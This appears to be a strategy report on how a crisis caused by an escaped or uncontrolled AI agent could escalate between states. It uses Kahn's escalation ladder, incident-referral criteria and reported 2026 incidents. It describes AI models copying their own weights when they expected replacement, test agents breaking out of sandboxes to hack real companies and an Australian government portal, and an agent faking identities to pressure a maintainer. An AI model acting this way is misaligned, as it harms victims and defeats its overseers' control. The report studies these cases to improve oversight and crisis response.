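# Modeling escalation in a crisis triggered by a dangerous AI system

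## Background: escalation, crisis stability and AI systems out of control

Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one party regards as significant. Strategists began to study it systematically during the Cold War, when a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union could have ended in nuclear war. They wanted to know how a crisis might grow and where leaders could still stop it. Their tools (ordered lists of moves, simple two-player games, exercises with officials) can also help with a newer kind of crisis that begins with a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system.

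An AI system that damages another country's networks may look to that country like a weapon of the state it came from. The victim sees intrusions from foreign machines but cannot tell from these alone whether a ministry ordered them, a thief is running a stolen copy of the system, or the company that built it has lost control. The victim's attempt to stop the system may also look like an attack, because it can mean breaking into or disabling computers on the other state's territory. The two governments could therefore end up fighting each other even if both want the system shut down.

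Ordinary cyber conflict already has a version of this problem. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists three ways in which cyber operations could cause trouble between nuclear-armed rivals. A state could mistake espionage for an attack, malware could spread accidentally from other systems to nuclear-related ones, and a state could blame its opponent for a third party's operation. In each case, a human operator with some purpose is behind the operation. If an AI system is out of control, there may be no such person, and a state's truthful denial that it ordered the operation becomes harder to believe.

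### Weights, exfiltration and uncontrolled agents

Developers train a modern AI model with a program that processes an enormous amount of text or other data and adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output is useful. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The file for a large model would fit on a few portable disks. The computing power is harder to obtain, because running such a model at speed takes many specialized chips.

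Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of model weights out of their developer's systems. A thief, such as a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee, may copy the weights, or the model may copy them itself if it can reach the machines that store them. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for some time. The developer can do little about it afterwards, because the new holder can make further copies.

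An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run programs, log in to accounts and send messages, and it can use the result of one step to choose the next. An agent is uncontrolled when it is acting on computer networks and its operator can no longer direct or stop it. The agent need not be malicious, since a badly specified task could be enough to cause this.

Stolen weights do not always lead to an uncontrolled agent, since the thief may keep control of the copy. The victim of an attack would want to know whether a thief or an uncontrolled agent was behind it, because a threat might influence a thief, or the government behind the thief, but would not obviously influence an agent that nobody commands. This report uses "attribution" to mean establishing who or what caused an attack and whether anyone intended it. "Containment" means action to stop the AI system itself, as distinct from action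 to coerce or punish a state.

### Kahn's ladder

The best-known model of escalation comes from Herman Kahn, an American physicist who turned to nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. His *On Escalation* (1965) sets out an escalation ladder, a list of the moves open to the parties, ordered from mild to extreme, that analysts can use to reason about which moves may follow others. The ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups. Six thresholds separate the groups, and the parties see crossing one as a change in the kind of conflict, not only in its degree. The table shows selected rungs from the full ladder in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022).

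| Group and rungs | Sample rungs | Threshold before the next group |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis maneuvering (1–3) | Solemn and formal declarations (3) | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises (4–9) | Show of force (5); dramatic military confrontations (9) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises (10–20) | Large conventional war (12); barely nuclear war (15) | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises (21–25) | Local nuclear war, as an example to the enemy (21) | Central sanctuary |
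| Exemplary central attacks (26–31) | Demonstration attack on the enemy's interior (26) | Central war |
| Military central wars (32–38) | Formal declaration of general war (32) | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars (39–44) | Spasm or insensate war (44) | None |

"Central" here refers to the superpowers' own homelands, which both sides spare until the fourth threshold. Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College, gave a more recent example of a threshold in the British magazine Prospect. He would hardly call it escalation if Russia flew more sorties over Ukraine, but he thinks a Russian strike on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would take the war to a new level.

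Kahn placed rung 15, "Barely nuclear war", below the threshold called "no nuclear use", although it involves a nuclear explosion. He reasoned that the other side would presumably accept the explosion as an accident or a limited episode. The same explosion can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on what the victim believes about intent. According to the rung descriptions in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, Kahn's rung 15 also includes the deliberate use of a weapon by a party that tries to make it look unintentional. An AI incident could likewise be a real accident or a staged one, and the two could look much alike.

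In a passage from the book collected by the Hudson Institute, a think tank he helped to found, Kahn calls the ladder a "methodological device". Elsewhere he called it a "scenario generator". Rather than forecasting events, it lists the options in a two-sided confrontation and shows the many paths between a minor crisis and all-out war, none of them inevitable. Kahn intended it partly to break the habit of assuming an immediate massive response. He used to ask audiences what President Johnson would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York City. By 1965 the overwhelming majority said that Johnson should call Moscow on the hot line. Kahn believed that five years earlier most people would have chosen some kind of massive response without even investigating. That comparison rests on his impression as a lecturer, not on a survey.

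### Why critics find the ladder too orderly

Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, told Prospect that Kahn's ladder is "too neat" and can be dangerously misleading when readers detach it from his explanations. A more serious objection is that an opponent may not understand a move as it was intended. The historian Beatrice Heuser pointed out that strategists have long assumed it will, and that the Cold War record makes this assumption very questionable. Kahn knew of the difficulty and sketched a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed from the American one, but people working from a single ladder can still easily forget that the other side has its own.

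Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, goes further and argues that the escalation ladder rests on expectations of proportionate response and ideas of deterrence that not all states share. Rivals now interfere deep inside each other's societies through cyber operations and disinformation, and they don't agree on how escalatory such acts are. Hersman therefore expects that in some crises states could fall through a "wormhole", moving from a contest well below open warfare to a strategic crisis without passing the rungs between. The argument relies more on trends and hypothetical cases than on crises that have taken this course, and it gives analysts little help in predicting where such jumps might occur. It is still a sound warning against assuming that a crisis will pass through every stage.

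Real crises are also hard to place on the ladder. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Kahn's book, observed that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 seemed to reach only rung 9, despite the terror it caused. One could argue for rung 11, "super-ready status", since the United States raised its forces to the alert level DEFCON 2. Either way, the number is a poor measure of the danger. Georgetown Security Studies Review compared events in the war in Ukraine up to October 2022 with Kahn's rungs and found that the order held fairly well, although some rungs came late or not at all. It concluded that the ladder remains useful if analysts adapt it to the case. This was a weak test, because analysts who can adapt the rungs after the event are likely to find a fit.

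States can also escalate unintentionally, which the ladder metaphor does not capture because people climb ladders on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm. The footing is irregular, and neither the people on the slope nor those watching can be sure how much another step adds to the risk. The two adversaries are roped together, so if one slips, he drags the other down.

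### Four kinds of escalation

Deliberate escalation means knowingly increasing the intensity or scope of a conflict to gain an advantage or send a message. The United States did this in December 1972, when it sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side taking it does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. In late 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after their governments had dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention, and China entered the war.

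Accidental escalation results from an act that no one in authority intended. Near misses are easier to find in the Cold War than clear cases. One occurred on October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, when an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party's act sets off a conflict between two states. According to the Modern War Institute, Cold War strategists worried that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, but this never happened.

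The kinds of escalation call for different remedies. A threat of retaliation may deter a deliberate move, but it cannot prevent a navigation error, and it does little to prevent inadvertent escalation, where the acting side needs to learn which actions the other side would consider escalatory. Real episodes mix these kinds. In August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against attacks that never took place, and the United States responded with air raids on North Vietnam. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes a possible modern example, in which a third party disguises its cyber operation against a state's nuclear command systems and the victim mistakes the intrusion for the prelude to a rival's first strike.

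Johnson writes about AI used by armed forces, but a crisis over an uncontrolled agent could also involve all four kinds of escalation. The agent's first intrusion would be accidental from its home state's point of view. A foreign government might escalate inadvertently by trying to contain the agent, and the response to those measures would be deliberate. The crisis would also be catalytic if an AI system that nobody sent can count as a third party. The standard definition is meant for actors such as states and terrorist groups, but the effect on the two governments would be much the same.

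The think tank CNAS (2024) found few conflicts in history that broke out without policymakers' authorization. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) likewise wrote that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation, though the Gulf of Tonkin looks like at least a partial exception. But requiring authorization does not ensure that leaders understand how an adversary will see their actions. Leaders authorized both the advance into North Korea and China's response, but Washington lacked an accurate idea of how Beijing would see the advance.

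### Crisis stability

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis, even if it fears that the other may strike. The idea comes mainly from Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In Schelling's example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly, but the householder might fire out of fear that the burglar is about to. The burglar can work this out and so has a reason to fire first, which the householder can work out too. Each round of reasoning about the other's fear may add to the pressure to shoot. Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it can trap two rational players who fully understand their predicament.

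The danger in the story comes from the advantage of shooting first, even if neither person is aggressive. If the second shot were as good as the first, both could wait and talk. Schelling's later test for nuclear forces, which Horowitz and colleagues quote, follows the same logic. Under that test, the balance is stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. In an AI crisis, the strike could be much smaller than a missile launch, such as disabling a foreign data center before an agent copies itself elsewhere. The motive could be fear of the rival, of the agent, or of both.

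### What a model can deliver

A model of escalation is useful mainly for finding which beliefs and moves matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that a government under attack does best to telephone its rival if it puts the chance that the attack was deliberate below 40 percent, and to retaliate if it puts the chance higher. Evidence that could move its estimate past 40 percent is then worth a great deal of effort. If a large change in another quantity, such as the cost of repairs, does not affect the choice, analysts can stop arguing about that quantity. A model also sets out the moves in order, which helps analysts find the points where a message, a delay or a piece of technical evidence could still stop the crisis.

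A model of such a crisis cannot give the probability of war. No war has yet begun with an AI incident, so there is no record to estimate from, and any percentage the model produced would mostly reflect the percentages its author put in. Even about nuclear war, Kahn wrote that no one really knows the probability that things will go wrong. Schelling gave one reason: even a government of cool-headed people is an imperfect system for making decisions, and a quick choice in a crisis may depend on who is present and which studies are complete.

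The work of modeling an AI crisis falls into steps, each of which uses the results of earlier ones:

1. Specify the event that starts the crisis, including what the AI system did and what each government knows about it.
2. Compare that event with the AI incidents of July 2026, for evidence on detection and disclosure.
3. Build an escalation ladder for an AI crisis, with its own rungs and thresholds.
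4. Work out when acting first looks better to a government than waiting.
5. Add uncertain attribution and time pressure to that choice.
6. Ask how a government could show that an incident was an accident. Words are cheap, so this calls for a costly signal, an act that others believe because a party with other intentions would find it too expensive to imitate.
7. Add hotlines and incident channels, the standing lines by which governments tell each other of serious AI incidents.
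8. Go back over the assumptions that came from nuclear strategy and decide which of them hold for AI.
9. Test the model in exercises and simulations, preferably with players who had no part in building it.

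## Specifying the event that starts the crisis

A scenario that opens with "State A's runaway AI attacks State B" is hard to model because it tells the players what caused the attack, which is the question that should trouble them most. A better opening describes only what someone could observe, such as cranes stopping at two ports and card payments beginning to fail an hour later. The designer writes down the true cause separately and decides what each party learns about it and when. In game theory, an "information set" is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move, and specifying a crisis largely means deciding which situations belong in each set. If B would see the same evidence whether A ordered the attack or lost control of the system, B has to choose one response for both cases.

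The description should also specify whose territory the machines are on, because a government that wants to stop the system may have to act abroad. It should leave out how the governments respond. If the opening event already includes B putting its forces on alert, the model cannot show whether B would have done so.

### Six triggers

The table compares six events that could start an AI crisis. The entries are judgments about how each event usually unfolds, and a designer may have good reason to depart from them.

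| Trigger | Who knows first | Who suffers harm | Likely suspect | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals weights | The thief; the developer perhaps weeks later | The developer and its home state | Rival states with skilled hackers | No; nobody can recall the copies |
| A criminal group steals weights | The thief; the developer if a ransom demand arrives | The developer, then victims of crime anywhere | A state, until the group shows itself | No; resale may spread the copies further |
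| A model copies itself out | Possibly nobody; later the developer, from its logs | Nobody at first | An intruder or a dishonest employee | Only if someone finds every copy |
| An uncontrolled agent damages another country | Network operators in the victim state | The victim state's companies and public | The developer's home state | Most of the damage, yes; the agent's spread, perhaps not |
| Intelligence that a rival is running a system it cannot control | The rival's operators, then foreign spies | Nobody yet | The rival's government, for hiding the problem | Perhaps, while the system is still on known machines |
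| A false alarm | Operators of the failing system | Whoever relies on that system | A rival state or its AI | The outage, yes; retaliation for it, no |

A developer that finds a large unexplained transfer in its logs cannot easily tell whether a state or a criminal group stole the data, though the skill required is a clue. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3 of 5 on a RAND scale for protecting weights. A laboratory at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop hackers working for a government. Investigators of a successful theft would therefore probably suspect a state first. That is a reasonable guess but a poor basis for retaliation, because a criminal group needs only one lucky attempt and the thief's skill does not show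 which state was responsible.

Suspicion of a company can also extend to its government. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting the capabilities of American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The alleged method was distillation, training one model on another's outputs, which doesn't require stealing weights. Being aware of the extraction is also much less serious than ordering it, but officials might overlook that difference in a crisis with ports at a standstill.

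If a model copies itself out of the laboratory, people outside may not notice. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, cites tests that led several models to expect replacement. The models occasionally responded by copying their weights to an external server.

If an uncontrolled agent attacks, the victim usually notices first, and the attack may look like the work of people. OpenAI models left a test laboratory and hacked a startup. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) later described another case, from the UK's AI Security Institute. During a test, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

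The designer should also decide whether the agent resists. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls loss of control adversarial when an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental when it has systemic causes, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, suit the accidental kind. An adversarial system adapts to countermeasures, so Gruetzemacher proposes graduated steps, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. A neighboring state would find it hard to distinguish the more drastic steps from preparations for war.

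A public accusation based on intelligence about a rival's uncontrolled system could expose the source, and the rival has reason to deny the problem whether or not it exists. In a false alarm, the damage may be real and only the supposed cause mistaken. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, recall the outage of July 2024, when one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, rather than an attack, disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices worldwide. If such an outage came during a week of rumors about an escaped model, officials might spend the first hours looking for an AI system that had nothing to do with it.

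### What it means to undo an incident

Gomez and colleagues break reversibility into four layers:

1. Can anyone halt the process that is doing harm?
2. Can the responsible party regain the ability to direct or shut down the system?
3. Can anyone restore the earlier technical state, such as uncorrupted data?
4. Can society return to its earlier condition, including its trust in institutions?

Each layer has a quantity *D*, the fraction of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). Nobody knows *D* in the first hours, so the assessor starts with the highest value consistent with the first reports and revises it as evidence comes in.

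They also treat a permanent loss of control as all-or-nothing. If nobody can restore control, *D* is 1 at the second layer and at both layers after it. This rule is too coarse for a crisis between states. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so the rule would give the maximum score even if the victim's ports reopened within a week. It is better to track the damage to the victim separately from the number of copies still at large, because the damage affects how much the victim wants compensation or revenge, while the number of copies affects how urgently it wants to act against the machines.

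### When an incident becomes international

Even a severe incident can remain a domestic matter if one government can see all of it and stop it. Gomez and colleagues describe what can prevent this. Each regulator may see only a fragment of the incident, the one that sees the problem may have no authority over the machines, or the incident may move faster than governments can consult each other. All of this could happen with a model from one country that runs on servers in a second and does damage in a third. Gruetzemacher notes that once a system has entrenched itself globally, the response will require either coordination or violating other nations' sovereignty. That choice can turn a technical failure into a crisis between states.

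The RAND Europe study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger a government emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks took inconsistent approaches, and there was no consensus on the best warning signs. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited independent checking. The study recommended a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. It also urged governments to consider mandatory reporting and developers to rehearse their procedures for raising the alarm.

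According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the Chinese standards committee TC260 adopted for AI the four-phase system that China uses for natural disasters and public health emergencies, though much of the technical work remained to be done. In April 2026, Gomez and colleagues still found no operational criteria for moving a detected AI incident from national to international handling, so they proposed some. Gomez and Machado summarize the proposal in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*

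Gomez and colleagues use "escalation" to mean passing an incident up to the international level. "Referral" is a clearer word here, because the purpose is to prevent escalation of the conflict. An incident can end in a referral, an alert to other countries or no action. The assessor works through these criteria in order:

1. **Cause.** Was AI a causal factor? If this is unclear, the case stays open while investigators check.
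2. **Scope.** Does the incident fall in an excluded domain? The proposal itself excludes none.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights of a dangerous model left the developer's systems without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system? One "yes" is enough for a referral.
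4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor adds up their harm.
5. **Severity.** Has any recognized type of harm reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, refer.
6. **Spread.** Has confirmed harm occurred in two or more jurisdictions, or is harm spreading across borders in a way that requires containment abroad? If so, refer.
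7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? If so, refer.
8. **Near misses.** Did a narrowly averted disaster reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share? If so, send an alert.

The immediate triggers matter most for crisis modeling because they apply before anyone has confirmed harm. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, exfiltration of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A laboratory that detects the copying may never learn of an injury abroad, so such a rule can delay the warning until it is too late to help.

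Gomez and colleagues considered and rejected intent as a criterion. Assessors can rarely establish intent in the first hours, and they do not need it to decide whether other governments should know. The International Health Regulations, the treaty rules for reporting disease outbreaks, likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent allows contact before anyone has established who is responsible, when two suspicious governments need it most, but does not settle whether the victim should treat the other government as a partner or as the attacker.

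The team tried the criteria on ten documented incidents, which produced five referrals, two alerts and three decisions to take no action. Some of these outcomes are debatable. One alert concerned an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code, and nobody had identified its operator or underlying model. Arguably, nobody had a confirmed ability to shut the agent down, which would call for immediate referral. The team also discarded a case about Israeli military targeting systems as out of scope, although it says its proposal excludes no domain. A government that lost control of a military system might claim the same exemption.

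### Five warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow their scheme from intelligence work, where analysts track small signs of a coming threat. The scheme has seven indicators of a possible loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. It also has five warning levels above a baseline of 0.

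| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
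| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

Suppose a laboratory discovers that its most capable model has copied its own weights to an outside server. The model could help an attacker do serious damage. Nobody has found the copy or reported any harm. This case meets Gomez and colleagues' criteria for immediate referral.

The case looks much less urgent on the IST scale. One incident in a deployed system, with one indicator (unauthorized acquisition of resources), fits level 2, which covers sporadic anomalies. If investigators also count the copying as self-preserving behavior, the case fits level 3. Evidence that the model hid the transfer points toward level 4, but the scale's wording doesn't make clear whether concealment alone is enough. If a human thief had copied the same file, none of the indicators would apply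 and the level would not change, although the case would still qualify for referral.

The opposite disagreement is also possible. Several research teams might find deception in controlled tests, which could justify level 2 even though there is no incident to refer.

The IST scale mainly measures how far loss of control has developed across AI systems, while the referral criteria apply to a particular event or cluster of events. A government should therefore not wait for the warning level to rise before contacting others about missing weights. The level is more useful for estimating what officials believe before a crisis begins. At level 1, ministers in the victim state would probably dismiss talk of a runaway model as an excuse, whereas at level 4 they would already know of similar cases.

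### The running case

The following case is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. It combines two kinds of event, a model escaping by copying itself elsewhere and an uncontrolled agent damaging another country.

A laboratory in State A uses its most capable model as an agent for internal engineering work. Nine days before the crisis, the model copies its weights to rented servers in four countries, including A. The copies pay for the servers through stolen accounts and break into companies in State B. At hour 0, these intrusions stop cargo handling at B's two largest ports and interrupt much of its payment network. B loses $200 million a day, but nobody has died. The figures in this scenario are illustrative.

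The true cause is that nobody ordered the attack and nobody is directing the copies. B does not know this and has three explanations:

- **Attack by A:** A's government is using the model as a weapon.
- **Use by a third party:** a criminal group or another state stole the model and is using it against B.
- **Uncontrolled agent:** the model is acting without human direction.

B's best response depends on how likely it considers each explanation. If A ordered the attack, B may want to coerce or punish A. If a third party is responsible, that party may want A and B to fight, in which case retaliating against A would serve its purpose. If the agent is uncontrolled, B needs to contain it and probably needs A's help to do so.

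The next table lists what each party knows, assuming that the governments have exchanged no private information and that neither has acted against the other. This leaves room for later moves to change what the parties know.

| Time | Laboratory in A | Government of A | Government of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Has noticed nothing | Sees news of the outages; has no warning from the laboratory | Knows that ports and payments are failing, but not why |
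| Hour 24 | Has found the transfer of nine days earlier (illustrative) and told A's government; cannot say whether an employee, an intruder or the model made it | Knows that weights are missing and suspects theft; its agencies deny ordering an attack | Has traced the intrusions to servers in four countries (illustrative), including A; suspects AI because of their speed |
| Day 7 | Has logs showing that the model started the transfer while working as an agent; cannot prove that no outsider manipulated it; cannot shut down the copies | Finds the laboratory's account probable; cannot fully exclude an outsider or a rogue official | Has recovered a copy of the weights in a third country and matched it to the laboratory's model; has found no trace of a human operator |

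At hour 24, A's government knows that the weights left the laboratory before the attack, which is the most important piece of evidence that B lacks. The laboratory's discovery would justify immediate referral under the proposal by Gomez and colleagues, even if nobody had connected it with the ports. A's leaders know that they didn't order the attack, but they depend on their agencies' reports to know whether anyone below them did.

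By day 7, B has better evidence about the model but still little about intent. The recovered weights would match the laboratory's model under all three explanations, so the match alone should not make B think an attack by A is more likely than the other two. B has found no traces of a human operator, which fits an uncontrolled agent, but a careful attacker would also try to leave none. A designer can therefore change the hidden cause to a third state that manipulated the model into copying itself, without changing the table, and see whether the players notice that their evidence does not rule this out.

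## What the incidents of July 2026 show about detection and disclosure

In the running case, a laboratory does not notice for nine days that its model has escaped, then discovers within a day of the first damage that the weights are missing. Incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 provide real dates against which to check such assumptions. In the best documented one, AI agents that the American developer OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. For about a week, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.

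### From the first signs to the public account

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The company was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet.

Warning signs had appeared weeks earlier. By May 26, agents in training runs had gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of this, along with messages that agents were leaving for one another. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on July 4, an internal service failed, and the next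 day responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7.

| July 2026 | What happened | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents under test reached the public internet | Nothing | Had just repaired the compromised service |
| 11–13 | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Detected the intrusion and cut off access by July 13 | Had not noticed |
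| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said that it had told law enforcement | An autonomous agent was responsible; its model and operator were unknown | Had heard of the attack by July 17, when it asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests | No change | Its agents had misbehaved internally; it saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | The companies compared evidence | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | The same |
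| 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The same | The same |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the attacker's model might be either a commercial model whose user had bypassed its restrictions or a freely downloadable model that had none. Neither was right, and the disclosure did not list the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test. Players in an exercise should therefore be free to propose explanations that the designer did not anticipate.

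The two companies needed each other's evidence to find the cause. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a worried customer. If the two companies had been hostile governments, that earlier contact could later have looked like a pretense.

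### How long each step took

The delays below are counted from 04:38 UTC on July 11, the time OpenAI's report gives for the first confirmed exposure of data from Hugging Face's production systems.

| Delay | End point | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Act to detection by the victim | Hugging Face cut off access, July 13 | At most about 2.5 days |
| Act to detection by the developer | Alert at OpenAI, 12:03 UTC on July 19 | 8 days 7 hours |
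| Act to attribution | The companies linked their investigations, July 20 | About 9 days |
| Act to public account of the cause | OpenAI's disclosure, July 21 | About 10 days |

Each figure is about three days longer if counted from July 8, when the agents reached the internet. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face had to correct the duration it published. The campaign it could reconstruct lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside its systems.

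Even the figure of 8 days and 7 hours makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because the July 19 alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, but the responders saw a test behaving oddly and did not recognize a danger to outsiders. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response also did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

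A model of the crisis should therefore split "the laboratory notices" into three steps. An alert has to come in, someone has to understand it, and the news has to reach a person with the authority to stop the system or warn others. Each step can take days. OpenAI's later plan includes clearer rules on who may pause a run and when, which could shorten the last step.

Stopping the system takes time too. OpenAI began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. By July 23 it believed it had shut down all work using the research model's family, but it found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. OpenAI was searching its own machines, while State A's laboratory would have to find copies on rented servers in four countries.

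### A Chinese model in the investigation

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used its own computers to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The company estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

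In a crisis between states, the victim's investigators might face the same refusals from models made in the country they suspect. They might also fear that the foreign provider would see their evidence or cut off their access. Running an open-weight model locally solves both problems, but it does not guarantee a sound analysis. If the model came from a third state with a stake in the dispute, skeptics could easily use that to dismiss its findings. B would benefit from choosing and testing a model before it needs one, as Hugging Face advises other defenders to do.

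### Intrusions that the targets had missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations in total. Anthropic began the review on July 23, identified all three incidents by the next day, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

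The earliest of these intrusions took place in April, so it had gone undetected for at least twelve weeks. The review also missed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which Anthropic reported in a later assessment. Its staff found that intrusion only in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four.

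The later assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, the company had described them mainly as operational failures in which the models had internet access by mistake and took real targets to be part of a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against it. It also regrets relying so heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. This revision is to Anthropic's credit, but a similar one would be awkward in a crisis, because A's government might pass the laboratory's first explanation to B in good faith and have to withdraw it some weeks later.

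Meta disclosed less. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), published on August 6, reported Meta's confirmation that one of its models had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. Meta attributed the model's internet access to a configuration error by Irregular, an outside company that runs its security tests. Other details came from unnamed sources. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular replied that this was the same problem with its test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed.

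Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular. Google said the model stopped in each case once it had determined that the company was real. Google publicly confirmed the intrusions in late September, nearly four months later, but this delay does not show when Google found out about them.

Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests, so these cases are not independent evidence of how often agents escape. But they show that one contractor's mistake can affect several developers at once, which is the kind of pattern that Gomez and colleagues' referral criteria are meant to catch.

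### What governments did

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that on June 18 an OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance program. OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing older activity. On September 10, 84 days after the intrusion, it emailed a public inbox at the agency that runs the portal, and an official read the message the next day. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details a week after that.

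OpenAI knew for almost four weeks of the 84 days. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Many investigators would be tempted to wait too, but an incomplete warning in August would have been more useful to the victim than a fuller one in September.

Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and criticized OpenAI's response. Although the two parties were friendly and the intrusion was minor, they still disagreed about the basic facts more than three months after it happened. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), Albanese alleged that the model had written files to an internal server, which investigators were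 still examining, while OpenAI described only access to aggregate statistics and file names. Both said there was no evidence of access to personal records.

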